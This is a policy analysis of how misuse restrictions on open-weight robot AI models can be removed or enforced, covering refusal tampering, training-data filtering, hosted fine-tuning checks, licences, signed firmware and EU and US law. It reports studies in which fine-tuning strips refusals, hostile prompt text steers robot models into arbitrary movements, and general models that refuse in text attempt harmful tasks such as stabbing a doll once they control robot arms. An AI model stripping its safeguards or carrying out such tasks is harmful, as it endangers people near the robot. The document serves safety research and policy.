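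Tse and colleagues think the danger of misuse of the very largest open models lies mainly with well-resourced groups, because running and retraining these models takes so much computing power and skill. This limit mostly doesn't apply to robot models, since a model small enough to run on a robot is also small enough for many more people to retrain.

### How refusals hold up

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured tamper resistance, or how much further alteration a safeguard in the weights survives. They tested 21 open-weight language models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, against nine kinds of tampering. Some imitated a developer who accidentally weakens a model's refusals while adapting it for a harmless purpose, and others imitated someone trying to remove the refusals. For each pairing of model and method, the researchers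 ran 40 trials with different settings and reported the most harmful result.

The researchers scored harm with StrongREJECT, which rates each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. A high score can be misleading, because heavy retraining can make a model much less capable. When the researchers set no limit on lost ability, one Qwen model with 8 billion parameters fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. It complied with harmful requests, but its answers may have been of little practical use. The main results therefore count only tampering that lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by at most a tenth of its original value, so a model that started at 59% had to score at least about 53% afterward.

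Even with that limit, all 21 models had worst scores above 0.74. Among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with no added defence, the worst scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Size didn't help in a smaller follow-up, where a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93 and its 8-billion-parameter relative reached 0.83.

These models included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added a defence against tampering. CRL, a development of circuit breaking, and TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering, did best.

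| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Worst harmfulness after tampering (0 to 1) | MMLU-Pro score before tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.88 | about 45% |
| CRL | 0.87 | about 45% |
| TAR | about 0.76 | about 18% |

CRL made almost no difference to the worst case, though it helped against accidental damage. TAR made some difference, but the model lost most of its ability on the test. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. A company that wants to sell a capable model is unlikely to accept that loss.

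Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, with much the same outcome. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, no better than guessing on a test with up to ten options per question, and deliberate tampering still brought average harmfulness to at least 0.70. Against a much weaker attack, a defence called Booster, once the researchers had tuned it, cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. But neither of the two defences they tuned could bring the score below 0.82 against full-strength tampering. A defence like this might stop a weak attack, which is useful if nobody else has already published an altered copy.

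Developers' own tests have tended to overstate how well such defences work. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers often report a defence withstanding thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. When outsiders ran the tests, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps. The *Singapore Consensus* on AI safety research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) repeats the figure of several hundred steps for unlearning methods built to resist tampering.

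### Leaving the knowledge out

TamperBench's experiments cover models that are capable of harmful tasks but refuse to do them. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it works better to keep a model from learning harmful skills at all. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), varying only how they filtered the training data.

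They studied biology relevant to weapons. To avoid handling dangerous material, they measured related but harmless knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25%. They trained the unfiltered model until it reached 50%. The filter flagged any document containing at least two words from a list. In one version, a small text classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back.

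The strictest filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. Many of these were probably harmless, since an ordinary virology paper uses many of the same words as a dangerous one, and the researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little. They still found no loss in unrelated abilities, and filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on text about the missing subject, 300 million tokens in all. This was more than ten times what defences added after training withstood. That much further training is a serious obstacle for a determined individual, but it may be less of one for an organised group, since 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data.

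Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplied, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, so the two methods complement each other. But no defence in the study withstood further training combined with supplied information. The models were also small and deliberately not trained as chatbots, so the result may not apply to the much stronger models that companies now release.

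### A broader skill is harder to filter out

One commercial release suggests that removing training material is less effective when the unwanted ability is less self-contained than a narrow area of biology. The Next Web (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous Kimi model's 33%.

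With filtering, the model failed 19% of the time instead of the 9.5% it would have without it, and still succeeded at about four tasks in five. It gained 48 points on its predecessor when it would otherwise have gained 57.5, so filtering gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Filtering probably didn't reduce the score more because much of hacking is ordinary programming, such as reading code, finding mistakes and writing scripts, and Moonshot had every reason to keep making its model better at that. The two scores don't measure tamper resistance. They show what the model could do before anyone retrained it, and Moonshot made the weights public on 4 November, which allowed others to do so.

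### How much weight the experts put on these safeguards

The *Singapore Consensus* describes careful selection of training data as "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release", but adds that nobody yet knows which kinds of ability it works for. The *International AI Safety Report* says that filtering training data can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added later, but may also damage useful abilities. It also says that it remains uncertain how well any of these safeguards would work against real attackers.

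These two judgements are not fully independent. The *Singapore Consensus* cites *Deep Ignorance* for the tenfold advantage, and Stephen Casper, one of that study's two lead authors, was also a lead writer of the consensus and a member of the safety report's writing group. He also co-wrote *TamperBench*. The finding may well be right, but the defence's developers tested it themselves, so the result deserves the caution that Casper's review recommends for other defences.

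Both documents recommend another kind of test, in which the developer retrains its own model for harm before release and measures how dangerous it becomes. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models in 2025 and reported that the altered versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability. This test assumes that the safeguards will fail and measures how much that would matter. It may suit robots better than a count of training steps, because removing the refusals from many robot models may barely change what someone could do with them.

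### Whether filtering can work for movement

Knowledge about biological weapons is rare and almost no customer needs it, whereas robot skills are common and most customers need them. Walking, keeping a moving person in view and closing a hand around a handle all serve both good and bad uses. If a developer removed every example of gripping a handle and squeezing a trigger from the training data, the robot couldn't operate a drill or a spray bottle.

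A developer could filter dangerous knowledge out of the model that plans a robot's work with some hope of success, but would gain little by filtering the model that moves its hands. NVIDIA presented its newest robot model, GR00T 2, at a robotics conference on 9 November 2026. 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, describes a test in which a robot laid filter paper in a laboratory funnel and wetted it. The robot succeeded 65% of the time after learning the task from human demonstrations alone. The movement is the same whatever the chemist is making. A dangerous experiment also requires knowledge of substances, quantities and conditions, which is the kind of rare knowledge that filtering has kept out of language models.

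The training data make filtering harder still. According to 易, the data for GR00T 2 consist of about 403,000 hours of first-person video of people, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with hand-held grippers, and 23,500 hours of robots under remote control. A word list is no use for searching silent video, so filtering it would require a classifier that recognises harmful activity by sight. Someone would first have to decide what harmful activity looks like when most of the movements are harmless.

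Even if a developer manages to leave a skill out of a model, the model might soon learn it. On 50 tasks that were new to the robot, GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstrations and 95% of the time after five demonstrations of each, which took less than three minutes of data. Customers want robot models to learn this quickly, but it makes 10,000 steps of resistance on a biology test a poor guide to how long a robot would remain unable to perform a simple movement.

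Removing knowledge can also undermine refusals. A robot that has never seen a rifle in training may not recognise one as a weapon, and so may not refuse to pick it up. For the restriction on armed robots, the developer would do better to teach the model as much about weapons as possible and then train it to refuse, even though refusals are easier to remove than the safeguard of missing knowledge.

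### Do robot models refuse at all?

A vision-language-action model outputs movements, so it can't write that it won't help, as a chatbot can. The closest it can come to a refusal is to stay still or put something down, and it will do so only if its training leads it to. According to a summary on NVIDIA's developer site, the company trained GR00T N1.7, the version before GR00T 2, on about 32,000 hours of real data and 8,000 hours of simulation. Demonstrations teach a robot how to carry out tasks, so the model has little to learn refusal from unless the developer adds examples of declining.

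GR00T N1.7 contains a language model, and such models often learn to refuse harmful requests before anyone connects them to a robot. Training on robot data may weaken those refusals, because in *TamperBench* even harmless further training did so. A developer has to test the finished model to measure how much the refusals still limit what the robot does.

Published tests give little reason for confidence in these restrictions. In *SafeAgentBench* (2024, revised 2025), Yin, Pang and colleagues gave hazardous household tasks to agents that used language models to plan their actions in a simulated home. The most cautious agent rejected only 10% of the hazardous tasks described in detail. Those language models could at least answer in words, whereas vision-language-action models output robot movements. Jones, Robey and colleagues tested the latter in *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language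 Action Models* (2025). They found that hostile text at the start of a task could make commonly used models perform practically any movement available to the robot, and that the text need not refer to anything harmful. Such manipulation differs from a plain request, but a refusal that depends on recognising harmful words would not have prevented it.

A developer could instead put the refusals in the planner, the model that decides how the robot will carry out a task. GR00T 2, for example, handles movement while a separate reasoning model plans the task and checks progress. Refusals in the planner protect against careless users, who will use the robot as delivered. An owner who holds the weights of both models can replace the planner with one that doesn't refuse and still use GR00T 2 for movement.

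General-purpose models with much more safety training can now control robots directly. These models are the best at refusing misuse, but for now most are too slow to react to a moving person. 易 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on a set of robot tasks and took 18.56 seconds to make each decision. The fast version of GR00T 2 predicts its next movements in about 0.124 seconds, roughly 150 times as quickly.

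### What the licence adds

Developers can use a licence to prohibit misuse that training does not prevent. The October 2025 version of NVIDIA's Open Model License (NVIDIA, 2025) automatically ends a user's rights if they bypass, disable or weaken a safety guardrail in the model without adding "a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". The exception is sensible because a hospital and a warehouse need different safeguards. The licence also requires users to follow NVIDIA's separate terms on trustworthy AI, and lets NVIDIA change the agreement to comply with laws and regulations. Users must then accept the new terms or stop using the model. This is the closest an open-weight developer can come to a recall, but users who lose the right to use their copy can still run it.

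The Open Model Agreement that NVIDIA (2026) released in April contains none of these three terms. Its licence is "irrevocable" and ends only if the user sues, claiming that the model or its output infringes a patent or copyright. Users must still obey export controls and sanctions, including limits on who may receive a product and for what purpose, but those laws would bind them anyway. NVIDIA also sells the processors that robots use to run its models, so it has a commercial reason to make the models as easy to adopt as possible.

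The licence terms depend on the GR00T version, and NVIDIA's pages give conflicting licences for one version. NVIDIA's model card (the description published alongside the weights) places GR00T N1.7 under the older licence, which includes the guardrail clause. The summary on NVIDIA's developer site, which NVIDIA labels as AI-generated, gives the licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict how people use the software. In *License not Apache 2.0 ?*, a user called hrayo712 had noticed the same conflict between the model card and the project's GitHub page, and asked for clarification. NVIDIA's *GR00T H N1.7*, a variant for surgical robots, carries the older licence, while its *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1*, released in July 2026, carries the newer agreement.

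The difference may not matter in practice to someone who wants to remove a safeguard. The guardrail clause protects only guardrails that a model contains, and a robot model that never learned to refuse may have no meaningful ones. There also seems to be no public case of NVIDIA ending anyone's rights under the clause. The company would first have to discover the breach, and it cannot see what happens on a robot that runs offline. The clause probably has most effect on companies that sell products openly, because they have lawyers, as well as customers and assets to lose. It is less likely to deter a person who plans to hurt someone with a robot, because that person already risks far worse than a licence dispute.

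NVIDIA has not yet settled the licence for its newest model, GR00T 2. Maldonado (2026), in *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre*, reported on 18 November that the weights would arrive in December and still had no licence. On 1 December, NVIDIA again presented GR00T 2 as an open model. If it releases the weights under the newer agreement, it will not be able to add a rule against misuse later to copies people already have.

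## Fine-tuning as a place to check

A general robot model seldom works well on a new machine until someone trains it further, whereas most people use a chatbot much as its developer released it. Robots have arms of different lengths and cameras at different angles, so the same command can produce different movements on two robots. Whoever runs this training can learn something about the robot, the customer and the job before the robot starts work, so the training stage is a natural place for a check.

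According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), developers usually build these models by fine-tuning a model trained on pictures and text. They fine-tune it on robot demonstrations, which pair camera images and an instruction with the movements a robot made. In this stage, called behaviour cloning, the model predicts a movement, and training adjusts its weights to bring the prediction closer to the demonstration. If the demonstrator moved the gripper 4 cm and the model predicted 1 cm, the error is 3 cm, whether the gripper held a spoon or a knife. The customer or an integrator often repeats this stage with demonstrations from their own robot.

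### How much data and computing it takes

Physical Intelligence (2025), a company that develops robot models, released the weights of its π0 model so that anyone could try adapting it to their own robots and tasks. In the company's experiments, 1 to 20 hours of data was enough to adapt the model to a variety of tasks, though the company warned that π0 might not work on every robot.

The computing needs are also modest. Physical Intelligence says its models need a graphics processing unit (GPU) with more than 8 GB of memory to run, more than 22.5 GB for a light form of fine-tuning, and more than 70 GB to retrain all the weights. The light form, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), fits on an RTX 4090, a card sold to gamers. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. Suppose one layer is a table of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, 16 million in all. LoRA might build the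 correction from two tables of 4,000 by 16, which together hold 128,000 numbers, less than 1% of the layer.

NVIDIA published a worked example for GR00T N1.7 in which a simulated humanoid moves an apple onto a plate. Its engineers recorded 400 demonstrations using a virtual-reality headset, and the training command uses a single GPU. NVIDIA's *Policy Post-Training (GR00T N1.7)* describes a larger run of 4 to 8 hours on eight GPUs with at least 48 GB each. That is 32 to 64 GPU-hours, or $64 to $128 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

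GR00T 2 needed only five demonstrations to learn most of the new tasks in NVIDIA's tests. 易 reports that the demonstrations need not come from the same robot. One arm learned to assemble a toy truck from demonstrations with hand-held grippers and succeeded 60% of the time. A robot still needs some general movement data of its own, however. A rule that applied only to large training runs would not cover any of this work.

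### When the provider does the training

With hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads data and the provider trains the model on its own computers. The provider can ask who the customer is and what the robot will do, screen the data, test the finished model, and refuse to serve it.

The identity check may work better for robots than for chatbots, because adapting a robot model can involve working closely with the customer. Physical Intelligence, for instance, said it was working with partners to customise its models for particular uses. A company doing that work could hardly avoid learning what the robot looks like and where it will operate. An organised group could still apply through a front company.

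Screening is harder because text filters often miss harm that is only implied. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) tested three filters on kitchen instructions that came with a harmful reason. The filters flagged 92% to 98% of the instructions that stated the harm bluntly, but at most 6% of those that implied it. Human annotators recognised the intent in 82% of the implied cases. To catch more than about half of these cases, most filters had to flag around 10% of harmless robot instructions. The test covered instructions rather than training data, but a provider that screens the text in uploaded demonstrations would face the same trade-off.

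Adding pictures doesn't remove the problem. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to judge whether a robot should proceed. Averaged over seven kinds of hazard, the model caught 77% of unsafe cases and wrongly stopped 10% of safe ones. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, but none of the threats to property. A provider could use a judge like this to sort uploaded recordings, but would need to know which kinds of harm it misses.

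Retesting avoids some of these difficulties because the provider examines what the finished model does, whatever data it was trained on. But the test has to distinguish a model that is cautious from one that can't do the task. One model in Karne and Balaji's study, OpenVLA-OFT, failed all 560 runs in which the instruction included a reason, harmful or harmless, because it couldn't handle the extra sentence. It would have appeared perfectly safe in a test with only harmful requests. Chen and colleagues therefore pair each dangerous task with a harmless one that needs the same movements. They also record whether the robot reaches the point just before harm, as well as whether it finishes. On one electrical hazard, a model called NORA reached that point in 62% of runs and completed the dangerous task in 34%.

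The last check, refusing to serve the model, works only while the model stays on the provider's computers. Many robot models have to run on the robot itself, so the provider must eventually hand over the weights. For these models, hosted fine-tuning gives the provider one chance to inspect the model before delivery.

### When the owner does it at home

An owner who downloads the weights and trains on their own GPU doesn't have to show anyone the data or the result. A company that rents out GPUs may know the customer's name, but it has no particular reason to look at the training data. The remaining restrictions are those the developer built into the weights before release, the licence terms, and the laws on what the owner does with the robot.

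These limits may still be enough for a careless user who doesn't want to remove a safeguard, although ordinary training can weaken one by accident. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, Llama 2, whose weights were public, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was available to customers only through OpenAI's service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that as few as ten examples designed for the purpose compromised the safety tuning, for less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) adds that fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safety tuning. Both models are now old, but the tampering tests on newer open-weight models found the same weakness.

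### Does restricting open weights miss the target?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, uses this history to argue against restricting open-weight models. If fine-tuning can strip safeguards from hosted models as well, limiting downloads closes one route but doesn't fix the underlying weakness. Restrictions also push some users towards unsupervised suppliers and deprive countries without large data centres of models they could adapt themselves. Gomes also finds a gap in the EU's guidelines for general-purpose models, which place a provider's duties on someone who modifies a model only if the change is significant. Removing a safeguard takes too little computing to count as significant.

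Toh and Jain reply that a provider can detect an attack through its fine-tuning service and withdraw access, but nobody can do either once the weights are public. They also point out that a safety evaluation of the original model doesn't carry over to altered copies. A host could test each altered version before serving it, but nobody has to test a copy that someone alters at home.

For chatbots, the reply seems stronger, since a shared weakness doesn't have to lead to equal harm. Gomes is right, though, that a hosted service is only as safe as the checks its provider runs, and a provider may still miss an attack it could detect. For robots, the provider loses some of this advantage once it delivers the weights to a machine it doesn't control.

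### Do refusals survive the move into a robot?

Nobody seems to have published the most direct test, which is to take a chat model that refuses harmful requests, train it to output robot movements, and count its refusals before and after. Related experiments from 2026 suggest that most of the refusals would disappear.

Some of the loss happens without any robot training, when a general-purpose model directs the robot. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes a growing field of "agentic robotics" in which AI agents write code for robots. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven general-purpose models five unsafe tasks, first as text requests and then with control of a two-armed robot. The models refused 73% of the text requests, but only 19% of the tasks when they directed the robot's grippers in simulation. On a real robot, six of the models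 refused 18% of 612 trials.

Four of the five tasks were dangerous only because of what the objects were, such as a can of compressed air that the robot was to put on a burner, so some models may have missed the danger. Missing the danger can't explain every result, because GPT-5.6 Sol refused every time in text to stab a baby doll, yet attempted it in every trial when given the same list of objects and control of the simulated arms. Each task had only one wording, so the percentages could change with different wordings.

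Refusal rates drop similarly when a model only has to locate objects in pictures, a skill that robots use to decide where to reach. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a model refused 78.0% of harmful requests when it answered questions about pictures, but 9.7% when it located objects in them. After safety fine-tuning on both kinds of request, it refused 92.9% and 96.5%, respectively. Training can therefore extend refusals to a new form of output.

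Robot training appears to weaken a model's internal signs of harm. Karne and Balaji trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate harmful from harmless instructions using the numbers inside each model. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful instruction above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe was almost perfect on PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside Physical Intelligence's π0.5. On π0.5, its score was 0.20 lower for implied harm and 0.03 lower for bluntly harmful requests. The robot completed 95.4% of the tasks with an implied harmful purpose, compared with 97.1% of the harmless ones. The study covered only one simulated kitchen and two robot models. A classifier that only counted words also scored at least 0.97, so the signal in PaliGemma may have partly reflected vocabulary.

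*Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes a similar loss of reasoning ability to training that fits a model too closely to robot data. Its method describes movements in ordinary language, so that the new data look more like what the model has already learned. This preserves perception and reasoning, but a model that still reasons well won't necessarily refuse harmful requests. NVIDIA's examples instead freeze GR00T N1.7's language model during the customer's training. That protects whatever the language model has learned about harm, but the parts that produce movement still change.

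### What harmless demonstrations teach, and what refusals can add

Fine-tuning can also make a robot more dangerous without removing any refusal, because it makes the robot more capable. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three robot models on demonstrations that contained no hazards, then tested them in 91 dangerous household scenes. In one scene, the robot is told to close a microwave door, but a cat is in the way.

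| Robot model | Harm before fine-tuning | Harm after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 19.0% | 34.6% |
| π0 | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| OpenVLA | 1.1% | 11.0% |

The three fine-tuned models never refused by holding still, but they failed at least 65% of the dangerous tasks, so their harm rates could rise further as they improve. A screen for harmful data would not have flagged the demonstrations.

Chen and colleagues found the same effect on a real arm. After fine-tuning on safe demonstrations alone, π0 completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the matched dangerous ones. They then trained it on an equal mix of normal demonstrations and refusals, in which the robot approaches the work area and returns to its resting position without doing harm. Its success rate fell to 0.4% on the dangerous tasks and was 47.4% on the safe ones.

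This is the best evidence that fine-tuning can add a restriction to a robot without making it much worse at ordinary work. In simulation, most of the remaining failures occurred when safe and dangerous tasks looked or sounded alike. Safety training may also not carry over to other hazards. Chang and colleagues tested a version of π0.5 that other researchers had trained for safety, and it caused harm in 20.9% of runs, slightly more than the ordinary version.

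Whoever trains a robot last determines which refusals it keeps. A maker or integrator could add refusals in its own fine-tuning, which would help with careless users. But an owner who later teaches the robot a new job may weaken those refusals without meaning to, as happened with chat models, and a determined individual could weaken them on purpose. The practical course for a maker that wants the refusals to last is to include them in every later round of training and retest the robot after each one.

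### The robot still needs a controller

In *Robotics will not have a clean Llama moment*, published in the industry publication *The Robot Report*, Jayaraj (2026) argues that a downloaded robot model is much less useful on its own than a downloaded language model. Jayaraj, who runs hardware engineering at an agricultural robotics company, describes a small quadruped that turned right cleanly but dragged its feet on the mirrored left turn, because its legs carried the load differently. A local control system has to turn the model's output into movement that suits the particular machine. Industrial motor controllers typically make corrections about 1,000 times a second, far more often than many robot models issue commands. Cameras also shift and tools wear, so a robot that passed its first test can fail weeks later.

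The obstacle is real, but Jayaraj's standard is the reliability that factory work needs, and misuse may need less. A robot that works 99% of the time fails about ten times in a thousand factory cycles, which a customer may not accept. A robot that works 60% of the time has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts (1 − 0.4³). This helps only someone who can try again after failing.

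Ready-made parts reduce the difficulty further. Commercial robots usually come with a working controller, and NVIDIA's platform includes one that keeps a humanoid balanced, along with tools for running a finished model on the robot. NVIDIA (2026) also supplies settings for several robot bodies, including Unitree's G1 humanoid. Someone who buys a supported robot can skip much of the work Jayaraj describes, though someone who builds an unusual one may need specialist help. Lawful and unlawful users face the same difficulty, so it isn't in itself a misuse restriction. A robot maker could create one by having the controller run only models the maker has approved, provided the owner can't replace the controller's software.

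## Firmware locks on robots and other machines

A controller that runs only approved models needs a way to identify approved software. Robot makers can use signed firmware for this, as phone and games console makers do. Signed firmware is good at keeping out strangers' code, but it has much less effect on what an owner does with the robot.

### How a device checks its firmware

The maker has two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it puts in every device. Before releasing firmware, the maker runs it through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short number called a hash. Changing one character of the file almost certainly changes the hash. The maker then combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature and ships it with the firmware.

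In a toy version of RSA, a common signature scheme, the private key is 7, the public key is 3, and each calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33. If the firmware's hash is 4, the maker calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a signature of 16. The device calculates 16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4, and compares this with its own hash of the firmware. If someone has altered the firmware and its hash is now 5, the two numbers differ. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, which is meant to make it impractical to work out the private key from the public one.

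At start-up the device repeats this check in stages:

1. The processor runs a small program that the factory stored in memory nobody can rewrite.
2. That program checks the signature on the bootloader, which loads the rest of the software.
3. The bootloader checks the operating system or the motor-control firmware before starting it.
4. If a check fails, the device stops or loads a recovery copy.

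A robot contains many processors, and this chain protects only the ones the maker included in it.

Updates use the same signature. An update file usually carries a model name and a version number, and the device can reject a version older than its current one, which prevents anyone from restoring a flaw the maker has fixed. A carefully designed device writes the new firmware to a spare area of memory and returns to the old copy if the new one won't start. The owner may choose when to install an update, but only the maker can sign one. In the United States, the maker of some foreign-made equipment also needs the regulator's permission for an update.

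Whoever controls the signing key and the update system can change every robot of the same model at once. Juraj Janosik of the security company ESET, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot*, warns that attackers prefer such systems to single machines for this reason. He recommends keeping emergency stops and operating limits in fixed rules that the AI can't override.

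A tamper log records software events and details such as the time of each change, the old and new versions, the account or tool that made the change, and any failed signature check. Each entry can include a hash of the one before it, so deleting an entry leaves a visible break. The log doesn't block anything, but it helps an inspector who later has the robot or a maker that receives copies over a network. If the owner keeps the robot offline, neither may ever see the log.

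### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key approved this exact code and that nobody has altered it since, but the code may still be faulty or even illegal. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the engine maker Cummins itself installed illegal devices for defeating emissions controls on more than 600,000 Ram pickups. A signature check would have accepted any code Cummins signed.

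Checking a firmware signature does not establish that a robot is being used lawfully. A four-legged robot can run the same signed firmware whether it carries a rifle or a camera. The check can support a misuse restriction only if the firmware contains a rule and receives the data needed to apply it, as with a cap on speed or force in a motor drive. The signature then protects the rule from alteration.

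A firmware lock protects a misuse restriction much better against a remote attacker than against the robot's owner, who has physical access and no time limit. The owner can also ruin one or two robots while trying to break the lock, refuse updates that would fix a flaw, or replace the computer that performs the check.

Once one person publishes a way to remove a restriction, others can use it without understanding it, because units of a model usually run identical firmware and accept the same key. Some drone owners have done this with modified flight firmware. The cost of each repeat in the earlier formula then falls close to zero. A maker can raise that cost by giving every unit its own secret, so that each removal takes new work. If the method exploits a flaw in the start-up program, which nobody can rewrite, the maker can't fix the flaw in robots it has already sold.

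### What EU law will require

Two EU laws will soon make some of these measures compulsory. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to Cristal Standards' *Understand the new Essential Health and Safety Requirements under the Machinery Regulation*. Section 1.1.9 of its Annex III requires makers to protect software that is critical to a machine's safety compliance against "accidental or intentional corruption". The machine must also identify its safety software on request and collect evidence of any "legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in it. Section 1.2.1 requires a log of interventions and of safety software uploaded after the sale, covering the five years after each upload, so that authorities can check compliance. The technical standard for these requirements, prEN 50742, was still a draft in 2026. It covers interfaces, cryptography and tracing logs, according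 to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026).

The annex also covers control from a distance. In the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, remote-controlled machinery must respond only to signals from the intended control units and must stop if no validation signal arrives within a set time. Autonomous mobile machinery must, where relevant, have a supervisory function that lets a person stop it, start it or send it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate when that function is off. This requirement resembles the expiring permissions that a maker could use against misuse, but the person supervising is normally the owner's employee.

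Some of the rules for AI in machines have meanwhile become less certain. In May 2026, the EU took machinery out of the part of the AI Act that applies directly to high-risk systems (Ståhl and Romani, 2026, *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*). The European Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the Machinery Regulation.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements more broadly. As adopted in 2024, it has required makers to report actively exploited flaws since September 2026, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products must then protect their programs and settings against changes "not authorised by the user". They must also let users opt out of automatic security updates and the recording of internal activity.

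That wording protects the owner and anyone the owner allows to use the product. The Machinery Regulation similarly requires control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts "from third parties". Its duty to log interventions also covers legitimate changes, including the owner's, and a company that substantially modifies a machine takes on the maker's legal duties for it. A maker might also lock safety software against everyone to comply. But the regulation's safety requirements don't include a ban on carrying weapons, so neither law requires a maker to build a lock that enforces such a ban against the owner.

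### What happened to diesel emissions controls

Counts of how many owners removed a restriction are rare, but the EPA has made one for diesel pickups. A modern diesel pickup has exhaust filters and catalysts managed by software in the engine computer. US law forbids removing these controls or selling products that defeat them. DieselNet (2020) described the EPA's count as apparently the first attempt anywhere to measure such tampering.

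EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimates that owners had the emissions controls completely removed from 557,478 trucks between 2009 and 2019, about 15% of the diesel pickups of that size class built with them. The agency started with sales records its investigators collected from 26 companies, and counted each sale of removal software, or of the device that installs it, as one truck. That seemed safe because the sellers locked each copy to one vehicle at a time.

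This gave 352,109 confirmed trucks. The rest, 37% of the total, came from scaling up incomplete records. Where the EPA had only a distributor's figures for a product, it estimated whether they covered 25%, 50% or 75% of all sales, and divided by that share. For example, 300 sales with an assumed share of 50% would count as 600 trucks. The EPA based these rough guesses on how many other websites sold the product.

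The EPA warns that this is not a national estimate. It leaves out 12 known products for which the agency had no sales data, and trucks whose owners changed the software but kept the hardware, but it may include products that buyers never used. The figures also don't show how effective signed firmware is, because the report doesn't compare trucks by how well their computers resisted alteration.

The figures do support the argument about repeated removals. The total came from 45 product lines made by 28 companies, an average of about 12,400 trucks per product line. Most of the owners needed no expertise because they could buy a product that someone else had developed.

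The removal software also stopped the truck's diagnostic system from showing fault codes or lighting the check-engine lamp. Software that removes a robot's restrictions could disable its tamper log in the same way, which is a good reason to keep the log on a separate chip or send copies elsewhere.

The trade's reliance on a few companies also made it vulnerable to enforcement. The EPA pursued manufacturers, sellers and workshops more than drivers, and by November 2020 it had resolved more than 70 civil cases covering over a million defeat devices. The maximum civil penalty was then $48,192 per act of tampering for a manufacturer or dealer and $4,819 for an individual, plus $4,819 for each device. The agency made defeat devices a national enforcement priority for 2020 to 2023. It could not use the same strategy against software given away anonymously.

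In January 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring criminal charges for tampering with vehicles' onboard diagnostics, though it kept civil enforcement available. The trucks and the statute had not changed, but sellers of removal software faced less legal risk.

Robot owners may be less likely to remove most restrictions than truck owners are to remove emissions controls. The EPA found that people removed those controls to avoid maintenance costs or to gain power and fuel economy. A restriction on mounting weapons costs a warehouse nothing, so few warehouses would pay to remove it. Limits on speed or lifting force are more like emissions controls, because ordinary customers would gain from removing them. A low removal rate is less reassuring for weapons restrictions, though, because a handful of armed robots may do more harm than thousands of slightly faster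 ones.

### Printers that must refuse to make guns

Two US states now want machines to run software that checks what their owners are making. New York acted first, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed its measure on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget, as PoliticsNY's *Hochul signs bills aimed at improving public safety* (2026) reported. The measure is a response to "ghost guns", homemade firearms without serial numbers. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) cites federal figures showing that privately made guns recovered in crimes rose from about 1,600 in 2017 to nearly 27,500 in 2023, though nobody knows how many were 3D-printed.

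*N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*, as published by Public.Law, prohibits a 3D printer from starting a job until an algorithm has checked the design file and found that it would not produce a firearm or an illegal firearm part. The manufacturer can build this block into hardware, software or firmware. The law also covers machines that cut material away, which are common in factories. A state library of known gun designs will help developers build the algorithms.

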